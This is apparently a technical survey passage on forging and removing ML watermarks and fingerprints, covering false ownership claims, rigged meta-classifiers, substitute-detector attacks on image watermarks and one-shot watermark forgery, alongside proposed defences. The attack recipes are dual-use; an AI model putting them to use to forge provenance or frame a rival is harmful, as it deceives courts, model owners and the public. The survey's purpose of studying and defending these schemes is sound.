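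A forged match could be used to frame a rival for theft or to discredit an accusation of theft. To frame a rival, someone could plant restyled images in a public dataset and hope that the rival trains on them. This would be difficult if restyled images had to make up anything like the 10% of training data that MOVE uses. Discrediting an accusation would be easier. The accused company could train a new model from scratch in front of witnesses and show that the meta-classifier flags it too.

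### An accusation that only the accuser can check

Keeping the meta-classifier private makes such forgeries harder, but it also prevents a court from examining the network used to make the accusation. Even an honest accuser can be badly wrong, as Li and colleagues showed for dataset inference, an earlier method by Maini, Yaghini and Papernot. Dataset inference measures how far each image has to change before the suspect model assigns it to another class. A classifier trained by the owner compares these distances for the owner's private training images and for public ones. A significant difference suggests that the suspect model learned, directly or indirectly, from the private images.

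To test this, Li and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 training set into two halves with no images in common. They trained a ResNet on one half and a VGG, a different architecture, on the other. Dataset inference flagged each model as stolen from the other, with p-values of 10⁻⁷ for the ResNet and 10⁻⁵ for the VGG. Adding noise to the VGG's training images only raised its p-value to 10⁻⁴. This probably happened because the two halves were so similar that both models learned similar features. In the main comparison, where the accuser had the weights, an independent model got a p-value of 10⁻³¹, which is stronger evidence of theft than for any model that really was stolen.

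A dishonest accuser can arrange such a result. MOVE's test compares the suspect with the benign twin, so a meta-classifier that outputs +1 for everything would not be enough. But an accuser with access to the suspect model can label its responses +1 and the twin's −1, then train *C* to separate the two. The test will then report theft whether or not any took place. An accuser who has to fix *C* in advance could label the responses of many unrelated models +1, so that *C* learns to recognise the twin and classifies every other model as stolen. Only the accuser has the twin, and the p-value does not reveal the fraud.

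Li and colleagues propose an official body to handle disputes, an idea that first appeared in MOVE's conference version, *Defending against Model Stealing via Verifying Embedded External Features* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2021). Companies would register every commercial model under a short code computed from its file, such as an MD5 hash. In a dispute, the body would have its staff demand the file that matches the registered code and run MOVE on it themselves. MOVE's query-only version would serve as a preliminary check.

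This solves the problem of getting access to the suspect model. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026), which marks each licensee's copy of a language model separately, likewise assumes that the owner will obtain a suspect's weights through channels such as court-ordered disclosure. A neutral operator also prevents the accuser from misreporting the test. But the proposal registers only the models, so an accuser who supplies the meta-classifier, the twin and the restyled images can still rig the test, even if the staff run it correctly.

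The registration also has weaknesses. MD5 is a poor choice because researchers have known since 2004 how to construct two files with the same hash, so a company could prepare an innocent file to hand over. A stronger hash function would fix that, but no hash can show that the registered file is the model that answers the company's customers. Every update, even a minor one, also requires a new registration.

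### False claims built on transferable trigger images

The most thorough study of dishonest accusers is by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*. They surveyed 16 ownership schemes in which the accuser gives a judge a set of trigger images with labels. The judge checks how often the accuser's own model and the suspect give those labels. For most schemes, the score of a model *F* on *n* trigger images is

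$$A(F)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[F(x_i)=y_i\ \text{and}\ y_i\ \text{is not the true label of}\ x_i\big].$$

If both models score above a threshold, the judge rules for the accuser. This is supposed to work because an unrelated model is unlikely to make the same mistakes.

Liu and colleagues also required the accuser to commit to the claim in advance by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the evidence with a trusted timestamp. A false accuser then has to prepare the trigger images before the suspect model exists. This is the strictest form of offline attack, except that the attacker lacks the suspect model instead of the verification model. The accuser still needs training data similar to the suspect's.

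The accuser trains a source model *F*₀ and *k* further models for the same task, then adjusts each image so that they all make the same mistake. For a chosen wrong label *y*, the accuser minimises

$$\mathcal L(F_0(\hat x),y)+\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathcal L(F_j(\hat x),y)$$

over 100 small gradient steps, keeping every pixel within 16 brightness levels of the original. If the scheme allows any wrong label, the accuser can instead maximise the loss for the true label and write down whatever label results. The finished images are ordinary adversarial examples, and they fool the later suspect because such examples transfer. The experiments used 100 trigger images, with ten additional models for CIFAR-10, eight for a ten-class subset of ImageNet and two for photographs of faces.

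#### The schemes that failed

Liu and colleagues attacked six schemes, each of which required a slightly different deception:

- Random-label triggers, by Adi and colleagues. An honest owner trains the model to give random wrong labels to unusual images. The false accuser perturbs images until the model gives wrong labels without any such training.
- EWE, which ties the mark to features that the model needs for its normal task. All the trigger images share one wrong label, so the accuser needs a targeted attack.
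- A blind watermark, whose trigger images come from a private encoder and look almost like ordinary ones. Its designers argued that nobody could forge a claim without the encoder. The accuser makes small adversarial changes instead.
- DAWN, which returns deliberately wrong answers to a small share of customers' queries. A secret key determines the wrong labels, but the accuser chooses the key, and can perturb images until other models give the labels that it requires.
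- A fingerprint made from adversarial examples that should fool stolen copies but not independent models. The accuser skips the step that excludes independent models.
- Dataset inference. The accuser perturbs the "private" images so that they lie far from every class boundary, then trains the classifier on those distances. The perturbation transfers, so an unrelated suspect shows the same pattern.

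The outcome depends on the judge's threshold. A lenient threshold is the highest score among several independent models. A strict one is the lowest score among models extracted from the source, which protects the innocent but lets a thief escape by slightly weakening the mark. Liu and colleagues considered the average over both kinds of model the most realistic choice. The table compares the average and strict thresholds with the scores of innocent models that shared neither training data nor architecture with the accuser's. For dataset inference, the figures are normalised effect sizes instead of shares of matching labels.

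| Scheme | CIFAR-10 score | Average threshold | Strict threshold | Amazon score | Average threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-label triggers | 94.3% | 29.0% | 48.0% | 68.4% | 42.4% | 59.0% |
| EWE | 69.3% | 32.9% | 64.0% | 68.0% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| Blind watermark | 94.3% | 61.5% | 100% | 68.4% | 55.5% | 56.0% |
| DAWN | 69.3% | 38.5% | 76.0% | 68.0% | 26.0% | 45.0% |
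| Adversarial fingerprint | 94.3% | 57.5% | 87.0% | 68.4% | 28.5% | 36.0% |
| Dataset inference | 100% | 81.4% | 72.8% | 99.9% | 14.1% | 8.2% |

At the average threshold, every false claim succeeded. Liu and colleagues write that only the blind watermark resisted at the strict threshold, but DAWN also resisted in this CIFAR-10 test, where the false claim scored 69.3%, below the 76% threshold. The blind watermark's strict threshold on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was 100%, so a thief could escape by changing a single answer. False claims scored higher when both models shared an architecture. On ImageNet, this raised the score for attacks that allowed any wrong label from 72.6% to 93.7%.

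The Amazon columns refer to Rekognition, a commercial service that detects facial features. Liu and colleagues did not know its architecture or training data, and prepared their trigger images on models trained with a public collection of celebrity faces. The result is less impressive than the one for CIFAR-10 because this task has only two labels. An attack that made Rekognition answer at random would score 50%, enough to pass every threshold in the table except those for the blind watermark and the strict one for random-label triggers. Still, 68% is well above chance, and without the attack, dataset inference gave no sign that Rekognition had learned from the celebrity photographs.

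False claims need few resources. Preparing the trigger images took between 9 and 19 minutes on one graphics processor, plus 18 minutes to train each additional CIFAR-10 model. The accuser's model can also be clearly worse than the model being claimed. One with 75.0% accuracy was enough to claim a CIFAR-10 model with 86.3% accuracy at every scheme's average threshold.

#### Possible defences

The judge could require the accuser to prove that the trigger images came from the prescribed procedure. Cryptographic proofs of this exist, but the procedure for watermarks lets the accuser choose the starting images, including adversarial ones. For fingerprints, the proof would also have to cover the training of the source model, which Liu and colleagues think would take far too much computation.

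A more practical check is for the judge to train several independent models and reject any claim that would also succeed against them. An accuser could try to extract these models through repeated disputes and then craft images that pass the check, so the judge would have to limit the number of disputes or charge for them. The check also takes more compute as models grow. Training 300 CIFAR-10 models, the number needed to rule out a false-accusation rate above 1%, would take about 90 hours at 18 minutes each, and training that many large commercial models would be infeasible.

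Alternatively, the judge could choose the trigger images. For watermarks, every owner would then have to involve the judge before releasing a model, even though few models ever lead to a dispute. For fingerprints, the judge can choose the images once a dispute arises. This defence fails for dataset inference, where the accuser can tamper with the training data beforehand, and for DAWN, whose triggers come from customers' queries. DAWN's customers could sign their queries to stop the accuser from altering them later, but a customer might be the accuser's accomplice.

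Innocent companies could also protect themselves with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 this reduced the score for a false claim from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1% and made training 3 to 30 times longer. The reduced score is still above the average threshold of 29.0% for random-label triggers, and an accuser can respond with larger perturbations.

All these results assume that the accuser had to commit to the evidence in advance, with a timestamp. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model that had one. Without a timestamp, the accuser can query the suspect model directly and craft images that fool only that model, which would also defeat a judge who tests the claim on other models. But a company whose model depends on rare or private data may be safer, since a false accuser would struggle to find similar data.

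### Counter-evidence from the accused

An accused party can also forge evidence. In *Forging the Unforgeable*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied public datasets in which the owner has added a trigger pattern to some images, so that any model trained on the data gives a planted label when the pattern appears. Their tool, FW-Gen, finds the marked images and trains a small generator to produce a different-looking pattern with the same effect. The accused then presents this pattern as their own watermark.

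They tested six kinds of trigger and found that the forged patterns were usually about as convincing as the originals, and sometimes more so. For a faint line on CIFAR-10 images, the original had a p-value of 5 × 10⁻⁵⁴ and the forgery 1.4 × 10⁻¹²¹. In this experiment the accused has the marked dataset and full access to the suspect model, so we can learn little from it about secret verifiers. But it shows that a highly significant test result cannot establish who made a mark first. The proposed remedy is again a timestamp.

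*Agentic Copyright Watermarking against Adversarial Evidence Forgery with Purification-Agnostic Curriculum Proxy Learning* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a protocol meant to work without registration. A hash function turns the owner's images into a sequence of labels, and the owner trains the model to output them. Because the hash fixes the expected labels, a claimant cannot simply write down whatever the model outputs. But a forger can perturb images until the model's answers match their hashes. In tests with 1,000 forged images, between 99% and 100% passed.

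Their defence is to compute the hash from the submitted image but give the model a "purified" version, in which another network has removed small perturbations. Forged images then passed only 7% to 12% of the time, about the rate expected by chance with ten classes. The pass rate for genuine evidence also fell, from 99% to 59%, or to 83% if the owner had trained the model to tolerate purification.

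The protocol follows Kerckhoffs's principle by publishing the method and hiding only the purifier's settings. However, the forger in these tests did not account for purification when attacking the model. MagNet's reformers played a similar role to the purifier, and Carlini and Wagner defeated them by attacking through many copies at once. The figures of 7% and 12% may therefore reflect the forger's weakness more than the protection that secrecy provides.

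### Ownership schemes since 2025

*FIT-Print* responds to false claims. It extends the false-claim attack to fingerprints that compare two models' outputs on a set of test images. The accuser reverses the usual aim and makes the images unusually easy, so that every competent model gives the same confident, correct answer and all models look related. Under the ModelDiff method, a single gradient step reduced the average distance between independent models and the source from 0.131 to 0.093 on photographs of dogs, below the 0.108 average for models that were derived from the source. The attack was weaker against another method, Zest, where independent models remained further from the source than the average derived model.

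The proposed solution requires a match with a specific signature, a string of +1s and −1s that the owner registers in advance. The owner perturbs the test images until the protected model's outputs produce the signature. A false accuser now has to make unrelated models produce the same string rather than merely agree. This requires targeted instead of untargeted transfer, which favours the defender. In the reported tests, every false claim failed and every derived model was still identified.

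Not every new scheme has such protections. *DeepTracer* (2025) still declares a model stolen if it gives a planted label to more than 20% of trigger images. Liu and colleagues did not test DeepTracer, but their transferred images made innocent models give the planted label at least 68% of the time.

*iSeal* (2025) describes a fingerprint that the owner trains into a language model using an encoder that depends on a private key. The key still helps the owner against thieves, but the judge, rather than the owner, assigns the queries and expected responses. A claimant therefore cannot search for queries that happen to suit an unrelated model.

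When the owner chooses the evidence, the main safeguard is to make the owner commit to it before release. *MeMark* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) hides 64 bits in a spiking neural network, whose units fire when an internal voltage crosses a threshold. The secret key consists of an input, a list of units and times, and the expected bits. Each bit depends only on whether the chosen unit is above its own threshold, so the verifier doesn't need a trained decoder, which someone could rig.

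A claim succeeds if at least 51 bits match. If each bit independently had a 50% chance of matching, a random key would pass about once in a million attempts. None of the 30,000 random keys in the experiments passed. But a claimant who has the model's weights can look up the state of each unit and write a key to match. Riaño and colleagues confirmed that such a key can pass, so they have the owner hash the key together with the owner's identity and the exact model file, and timestamp the hash before release.

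Committing to a key is not enough if the verdict comes from a trained network. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025) proposes a scheme for graph neural networks in which the owner also commits to the decoder, the threshold, and the procedure for calibrating that threshold on unmarked models. In a dispute, an independent auditor receives all of this and weighs the verification result alongside training records and licences. If two claims pass, or if there was no valid commitment, the auditor assigns no owner.

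The same procedure could work for MOVE. The owner would commit to the meta-classifier, the benign twin, the style and the test images, and could then no longer train a meta-classifier to fit a particular suspect. A meta-classifier designed from the start to label every model except the twin as stolen would still satisfy the commitment, so the auditor would have to test it on independent models that the owner had never seen. The owner would not have to publish the meta-classifier's weights, which would stay hidden from outside forgers as long as the auditor kept them safe.

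## Image watermark detectors attacked through substitute detectors

The forgers in these experiments attack detectors that look for a hidden mark in an image, and three watermarks recur. StegaStamp adds a hidden bit string to a finished image, and a trained decoder reads it back. Stable Signature retrains the last stage of an image generator so that every image it produces carries a bit string, which is also read by a trained decoder. Tree-Ring puts a pattern of rings into the random noise from which a generator starts, and its detector runs the generator backwards to recover the noise and compare it with the pattern. A Tree-Ring defender therefore keeps the pattern secret, rather than a trained network as with the other two watermarks.

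### Classifiers trained on marked and unmarked images

Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, trained a ResNet-18 as a substitute detector on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked images. It classified new images with over 99.8% accuracy. They then ran 300 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) on test images of both kinds to make the substitute classify marked images as unmarked and unmarked images as marked. The changes had similar patterns across images, so the researchers started each attack from the change found for the previous image.

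The AUROC measures the effect on the real detectors. It is the chance that a random marked image scores higher than a random unmarked one, so a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Tree-Ring's AUROC fell to 0.14 even when no pixel could change by more than 2 of 255 brightness levels. The table shows the results for larger limits.

| Largest change to a pixel | Tree-Ring | StegaStamp |
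|---|---|---|
| 4 levels | 0.035 | 1.000 |
| 8 levels | 0.002 | 0.923 |
| 12 levels | 0.001 | 0.492 |

These figures mix removal with forgery because the attack altered both marked and unmarked images. StegaStamp's 0.492 could come from removal alone, since an attack that scrambled every hidden message and left unmarked images looking unmarked would give an AUROC of about 0.5. For Tree-Ring, nearly every altered unmarked image outscored nearly every altered marked one, but this ranking does not show whether any unmarked image passed a threshold fixed in advance. Saberi and colleagues tested forgery separately, without the substitute detector, by blending photographs with a noise image that the watermarking system had marked.

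Adding noise to the altered images and then removing it with a diffusion model partly reversed the damage for Tree-Ring, raising its AUROC from 0.035 to 0.891 at 4 levels and from 0.002 to 0.531 at 8. The same treatment lowered StegaStamp's AUROC at 8 levels from 0.923 to 0.703.

The *WAVES* benchmark compared three ways of training a substitute, again with a ResNet-18. Every substitute reached nearly 100% accuracy on images held back from training. The table shows how many marked images the real detector still recognised after an attack, with its threshold set for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Results are averaged over budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8 levels.

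| What the substitute learned to separate | Training images | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked and unmarked images from the same generator | 3,000 | 49.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Marked images and real photographs | 15,000 | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Marked images from two different users | 15,000 | 49.2% | 99.9% | 100% |

The two watermarks with trained decoders resisted every version of the attack. Real photographs worked poorly as the unmarked training images, probably because the substitute learned to recognise generated images in general rather than the watermark. Saberi and colleagues had found that, for Tree-Ring, photographs worked as well as unmarked generated images. The disagreement matters because a forger can't get unmarked images from the same generator if the provider marks all its output.

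The results for StegaStamp are easier to reconcile, because Saberi and colleagues needed 12 levels to defeat it and *WAVES* tested only up to 8. The attack in *WAVES* was also weaker than its budget allowed, since it took 50 steps, each a hundredth of the budget, and so could move a pixel by at most half the budget from its starting point. StegaStamp's resistance in the benchmark is therefore little evidence that it would withstand a stronger attack.

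*WAVES* also tested forgery directly, with the substitute trained on images from the same generator. The forgery failed even at the largest budget, although the same substitute had successfully removed Tree-Ring marks. In the noise recovered from attacked images, the part that holds the rings had changed only about twice as much as the rest. This suggests that forgery failed because the attack disturbed the noise broadly, which is enough to erase the rings but not to reproduce their pattern correctly.

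The attack also failed to frame a particular user. With 100 users and the largest budget, the detector attributed 0.7% of one user's attacked images to the user the attacker had chosen. Random assignment among the other 99 users would have given about 1%, so the attack showed no ability to steer images toward the chosen user.

### Substitutes that embed and read messages

In *A Transfer Attack to Image Watermarks*, the attacker trains complete watermarking models rather than classifiers that only detect whether a mark is present. Each model has an encoder that hides a message and a decoder that reads it. The attacker's own encoders produce the marked training examples, so training requires no images from the defender. The experiments used up to 100 models, by default small HiDDeN networks with 30-bit messages, trained on random resamplings of 10,000 DALL-E 2 images. The target models were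 trained on images from Stable Diffusion or Midjourney, and some differed from the attacker's models in architecture or message length.

Each substitute decoder reads a string of bits from an image with the defender's mark. The string is meaningless because the substitute was trained without access to the defender's scheme. The attacker then uses PGD to find a single change to the image that makes all the substitutes read the opposite bits, stopping when 80% of the bits have flipped on average. If the substitutes and the defender's decoder respond to similar patterns, the defender's decoder will misread its message too. The attack failed when the attacker instead computed a change for each substitute separately and combined them afterwards.

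With 100 substitutes, more than 85% of marked images escaped detection by every HiDDeN target. For 30-bit messages, the attack reached a 100% success rate with 40 substitutes against a small convolutional network and 60 against a ResNet. When half the substitutes were StegaStamp models, over 77% of images escaped detection by each of five schemes, including StegaStamp, Stable Signature and two decoders with proven resistance to small changes.

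Simpler substitutes did far worse. A single ResNet-18, trained on 8,000 images with the defender's mark and 8,000 without, almost never helped an image evade detection. An ensemble of 100 such classifiers also had a low success rate, so success did not depend only on the number of substitutes. A single substitute watermarking model also failed, even when it had the target's architecture.

The successful attack could also make much larger changes. Its budget was a quarter of the full pixel range, or about 64 brightness levels, which is eight times the maximum in WAVES. Complete success against the ResNet required changes that peaked at about 36 levels on average. The attack may therefore have succeeded against StegaStamp and Stable Signature partly because of its larger budget, not only because of the better substitutes.

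All these results are for removal, which requires changing far fewer bits than forgery. The substitutes do not directly help with forgery, because they have not learned the defender's message or the patterns that represent its bits.

One result does suggest finer control than scrambling. The detector also flagged images in which nearly all the bits were wrong, since that is as unlikely by chance as nearly all being right. When the attacker required 90% of the substitutes' bits to flip, adding more substitutes eventually lowered the success rate. The defender's decoder was evidently outputting almost the exact opposite of its message, whereas scrambling would have left about half the bits correct. Substitutes trained without the defender's mark could thus push the secret decoder's bits in a consistent direction, at least when the image already contained a mark to reverse.

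A forger with one marked image might exploit this by altering an unmarked photograph until each substitute detector gives the same output for it as for the marked image. Nobody has shown that this works. The theorem in *A Transfer Attack to Image Watermarks*, which bounds the chance that each bit survives, doesn't show it either, because it concerns marked images. It also relies on quantities that the experimenters estimated by running the defender's decoder on attacked images, which an offline attacker cannot do.

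The attack may not work on an entirely new kind of watermark. DWT-DCT, an older watermark designed by hand, required more substitutes than trained watermarks did. *A Transfer Attack to Image Watermarks* therefore recommends developing watermarks with fundamentally different mechanisms and keeping them confidential, which would hide the detector's task as well as its weights.

### Forging from one marked image

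Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, succeeded at forgery with a substitute that had never seen a real watermark. Their network learns to prefer a clean photograph to a slightly damaged copy. They made the damage by generating random waves, lines and noise and adding them to photographs, changing each pixel by at most 5% of the full range. The network *R* gives each image a score, and training minimises

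$$-\log\sigma\big(R(x^{+})-R(x^{-})\big),$$

where *x*⁺ is the clean photograph, *x*⁻ is the damaged copy and σ is the logistic function. In every second batch, they also adjusted the damaged copy to raise its score, and trained the network to rank it below the original anyway. This is a form of adversarial training, and it makes the network's gradients point towards a visibly cleaner image.

Forging then takes three steps:

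1. Take one image *x*_w that carries the defender's mark, and repeatedly change its pixels in the direction that raises the network's score. This produces a cleaned image *x̂*.
2. Subtract the cleaned image from the marked one. The difference, *ŵ* = *x*_w − *x̂*, is an estimate of the watermark.
3. Add *ŵ* to any other photograph.

In the earlier experiments, the forger had to find a change that the real detector would accept as a watermark. Here, the forger uses the substitute to separate a genuine watermark from its picture, and the copied watermark already contains the correct bits. The substitute only needs to model normal photographs well enough to distinguish the watermark from them, so it doesn't have to resemble the defender's decoder. The forgery then succeeds only if that decoder reads the same pattern in a different picture.

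Souček and colleagues copied watermarks from 100 images to 100 others, using one source image for each forgery. The table shows the share of message bits that the real decoders read correctly; guessing would give about 50%. The last column shows the typical (root mean square) change to a pixel, calculated from the reported image quality.

| Substitute | CIN | MBRS | TrustMark | Video Seal | Typical change |
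|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model, 50 steps | 99% | 75% | 56% | 75% | 2.8 levels |
| Preference model, 100 steps | 100% | 79% | 57% | 80% | 3.4 levels |
| Preference model, 500 steps | 100% | 83% | 61% | 83% | 6.9 levels |
| Trained on real watermarks | 100% | 67% | 58% | 77% | 3.6 levels |
| Trained as an ordinary classifier | 60% | 53% | 52% | 47% | 2.6 levels |

MBRS messages have 256 bits. If the bits of unmarked images behaved like fair coin tosses, a threshold of 65% matching bits would give a false-positive rate of one in a million. The average MBRS forgery, at 83%, is far above that threshold. TrustMark's 61% would be enough for the same false-positive rate only if its messages had more than about 460 bits.

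The ordinary classifier performed poorly because no single threshold separates clean photographs from damaged ones. A clean photograph of grass may contain more fine detail than a damaged photograph of a wall. The preference model avoids this problem because it only has to compare two versions of the same picture.

More surprisingly, training on the four real watermarks gave worse results than training on artificial patterns. Souček and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the artificial patterns, since the network trained on real marks had overfitted. That network also changed the images less, so comparing it with the preference model after 100 steps is fairer. The difference is then smaller, and the network trained on real marks does slightly better on TrustMark, but the model trained on artificial patterns still does clearly better on MBRS. Knowing the defender's scheme gave the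 forger no real advantage here, so keeping it secret would not have helped the defender.

The forgery works when the decoder's output doesn't depend on the picture. CIN and MBRS add nearly the same pattern to every image, so a forger could also recover it by averaging many marked images. Video Seal adapts its pattern to each picture, so averaging fails, but whether the pattern suits the picture has little effect on its decoder. TrustMark was hard to forge, possibly because both its encoder and its decoder depend on the picture. The method is unsuitable for forging Tree-Ring and similar watermarks, which affect the objects in a generated image and their positions, because it cannot change those objects. The network can also treat natural texture as damage, and sometimes blurs water, trees, grass and clouds.

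### What each attack requires

The four studies make very different demands on the attacker. In the table, "levels" are brightness levels out of 255.

| Study | Images with the defender's mark | Other training images | Knowledge of the scheme | Size of the change | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saberi and colleagues | 7,500 | 7,500 unmarked | None | At most 2–12 levels per pixel | Removal and forgery combined |
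| *WAVES* | 1,500–15,000 | Up to 7,500 | None | At most 2–8 levels per pixel | Both, separately |
| *A Transfer Attack to Image Watermarks* | Only the image under attack | 10,000 | The general type of watermark | At most 64 levels per pixel | Removal |
| Souček and colleagues | 1 | A large public collection of photographs | That the mark is a pattern added to the image | Typically 3–7 levels, with no fixed limit | Forgery |

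An attacker can easily collect thousands of images with the same mark if a provider uses one message for everything, but this is much harder if the message changes with the user or the date. A defender can therefore obstruct the classifier attacks by varying the message or key. Wang and colleagues point out that this does not stop forgery from a single image. The preference model also needs training only once. Souček and colleagues trained theirs in 60 hours on eight graphics processors, and could then apply it to a new watermark, running 50 steps in about six seconds.

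### Tying the mark to its picture

In *Residual Transferability in Neural Image Watermarking*, Dong, Li and Wang (2026) investigated why some decoders accept a mark copied from another image. To avoid depending on any particular attack, they used the exact difference between each image before and after marking. They averaged this difference over 100 images, added the average to 100 unrelated images and measured the share *a* of bits that the decoder read correctly. Their score is max(2*a* − 1, 0), so guessing gives 0 and perfect copying gives 1.

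CIN scored 1.00, VINE 0.99 and MBRS 0.98, whereas HiDDeN scored 0.28 and RivaGAN 0.08. Differences in architecture explained the gap, while common differences in training did not. HiDDeN combines the message with the local features of the picture at every position, and its decoder retains information about position until a late stage. When Dong and colleagues removed this design from HiDDeN, its score rose sharply, and when they added it to high-scoring watermarks, their scores fell. RivaGAN uses a mechanism that adapts the pattern to the picture, and replacing it with a fixed pattern had a similar effect. The high-scoring networks also learned to read messages after training on fewer images, which suggests that ignoring the picture is a shortcut that networks learn easily.

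HiDDeN is thus hard to forge by copying, even though ensembles of substitutes removed its marks easily. However, a low score does not guarantee safety, because averaging over 100 images cancels whatever is specific to each picture, while a forger who works from one image copies that part too. For example, Souček and colleagues recovered 59% of Video Seal's bits by averaging 100 images and 83% from a single image.

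Dong and colleagues propose CoverLock for watermarks already in use, which computes a string of bits from the picture's content and uses the string to scramble the message before the encoder embeds it. The detector recomputes the string from the image it receives, so a mark copied to a different picture should unscramble to the wrong message. CoverLock reduced the average success rate of forgery on CIN, VINE and MBRS to below 0.25%, both for averaging and for the attack by Souček and colleagues. The forger in these tests did not know about CoverLock. A forger who knew about it could try to alter the new photograph until its string matched the original's, and might train a substitute for the network that computes the string.

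A later comparison in *TetherMark* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that forgery from one image is more dangerous than the original bit accuracies implied. Wei and colleagues copied marks between pictures of different objects in the same category, such as two wristwatches. In 240 attempts, the attack by Souček and colleagues succeeded 80% of the time against a version of TrustMark, 85% against Pixel Seal and VINE, and 100% against Robust-Wide. TrustMark's 80% is hard to reconcile with the 61% bit accuracy found earlier. However, Wei and colleagues counted accepted images instead of correct bits and tested one particular version of TrustMark. They also chose target pictures that resembled the sources, and this resemblance may make a picture-dependent mark easier to copy.

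Their own scheme, TetherMark, combines an ordinary hidden message with a second check on whether the picture shows the registered object. A secret key selects pairs of regions within the object, and the verifier compares their relationship with a private record made when the defender marked the image. The same attack succeeded against TetherMark 9% of the time, while 92% of legitimately edited images passed. A forger without the key who ran 1,000 optimisation steps against a public substitute succeeded 8% of the time. However, the defender must store a private record for every marked image and know which record to compare it with.

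## Identifying an image's generator: public classifiers compared with SPRINT's secret task

An image generator leaves traces in its pictures even if nobody adds a watermark. For example, it may slightly distort the balance of fine detail or favour certain combinations of neighbouring brightness values. Researchers call these traces fingerprints, and a classifier trained to recognise them can often identify which generator made a picture.

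Although a fingerprint is not embedded, a forger can attack it in the same way as a watermark, by altering an image until the verification model attributes it to a generator that did not make it. Most fingerprinting methods have a public task, naming the generator, so a defender can hide only the method and its weights, whereas SPRINT also hides the task. Researchers have measured both kinds of secrecy on fingerprints, which makes them useful for judging how much protection a secret verifier gives.

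### Direct attacks and attacks through a substitute

In *Smudged Fingerprints*, Yao and Juarez (2025) tested 14 published methods on 12 generators: six generative adversarial networks (GANs), three variational autoencoders and three diffusion models. All 12 were trained on the same collection of face photographs and produce images of 256 by 256 pixels, so a method cannot tell the generators apart by the subject of their images. Most methods calculate a fingerprint from the image, such as the strength of each spatial frequency, and a small classifier then predicts which generator made the image.

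In the direct attacks, the forger has the fingerprint calculation and the classifier, and follows the gradient through both. If the calculation has no usable gradient, for instance because it involves counting, the forger replaces it with a smooth formula or trains a network to imitate it. In the substitute attack, the forger knows only which 12 generators are possible. The forger collects images from each, trains a convolutional network to identify the source from the pixels, and uses that network to compute the changes to the image.

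Both kinds of attack used 50 steps of PGD and could change each pixel by up to about 6 of 255 brightness levels. Yao and Juarez attacked only pictures that the real classifier had identified correctly. A removal attack succeeded if the classifier then named any other generator, and a forgery attack succeeded if it named a specific generator chosen at random beforehand. The table gives the success rates in percent, using the best direct attack for each method.

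| Method and what it measures | Accuracy without attack | Removal, direct | Removal, substitute | Forgery, direct | Forgery, substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCloskey18: saturated pixels | 24 | 59 | 13 | 10.4 | 2.1 |
| Nataraj19: co-occurring pixel values | 91 | 98 | 85 | 51.6 | 11.3 |
| Nowroozi22: co-occurrence across colours | 87 | 85 | 85 | 12.1 | 10.2 |
| Song24-RGB: deviation from real images, in pixel values | 64 | 91 | 2 | 16.4 | 0.0 |
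| Marra19a: noise left after denoising | 67 | 100 | 10 | 97.9 | 0.5 |
| Durall20: power at each frequency | 81 | 100 | 99 | 57.7 | 18.2 |
| Dzanic20: decay of power with frequency | 79 | 99 | 100 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| Giudice21: frequency coefficients | 95 | 100 | 93 | 98.9 | 14.0 |
| Corvi23-R: correlations in the noise | 40 | 100 | 35 | 99.8 | 3.7 |
| Corvi23-S: radial and angular spectra | 27 | 77 | 15 | 9.1 | 2.5 |
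| Song24-Freq: deviation from real images, in frequencies | 84 | 31 | 71 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Qian20: learned frequency features | 90 | 91 | 82 | 18.1 | 12.5 |
| Wang20: learned image features | 98 | 100 | 78 | 99.6 | 5.7 |
| Song24-SL: deviation from real images, in learned features | 88 | 84 | 56 | 10.1 | 7.3 |

Averaged over the 14 methods, removal succeeded 87% of the time directly and 59% through a substitute. The success rate for forgery fell by a much larger proportion, from 44% to 9%.

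#### Why removal transferred to one method and not another

Wang20 and Song24-RGB are both easy to defeat when attacked directly, but attacks using a substitute classifier removed Wang20's fingerprint 78% of the time and Song24-RGB's only 2% of the time. Wang20's rate had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across runs. Wang20 is a ResNet-50 that learns its features from images, much as the substitute does. Song24-RGB measures how an image deviates from the set of real photographs, which a network does not need to compute when it is trained to identify generators.

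Yao and Juarez suggest that Song24-RGB's fingerprints form tight clusters, one per generator, and that small pixel changes rarely move an image out of its cluster. That can't be the whole explanation, because the direct attack moved images out of their clusters 91% of the time with the same budget, using changes that the attack through the substitute failed to find. Yao and Juarez also think such fingerprints are probably harder to attack using a network trained on the images themselves. In terms of the linear estimate, this would mean that the substitute's gradient alignment with Song24-RGB is low.

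The two methods that best resisted substitutes, Song24-RGB and Marra19a, identified the generator of only about two-thirds of unaltered images. McCloskey18 and the two Corvi23 methods also resisted fairly well but were even less accurate. For each of the four methods with at least 90% accuracy, attacks using a substitute removed the fingerprint at least 78% of the time.

#### How much control the forger had

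The target was chosen at random from 11 other generators, so an attack that changed the classifier's answer without steering it would hit the target in about one of every 11 successful changes. For Wang20, a 78% chance of changing the answer would give a forgery rate of about 7%. The measured rate was 5.7%, so there is no sign that the substitute gave the forger any control over which generator Wang20 picked. Dzanic20's forgery rate of 25.5% is well above the 9.1% maximum for a single unsteered attempt, and Durall20's is twice as high as Dzanic20's.

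Even these rates may overstate the forger's control. Yao and Juarez tried six step sizes on each image and counted the attack as successful if any one worked. If the classifier assigned the six versions to different generators, one could match the target by luck. An offline forger also can't tell which of the six versions to submit.

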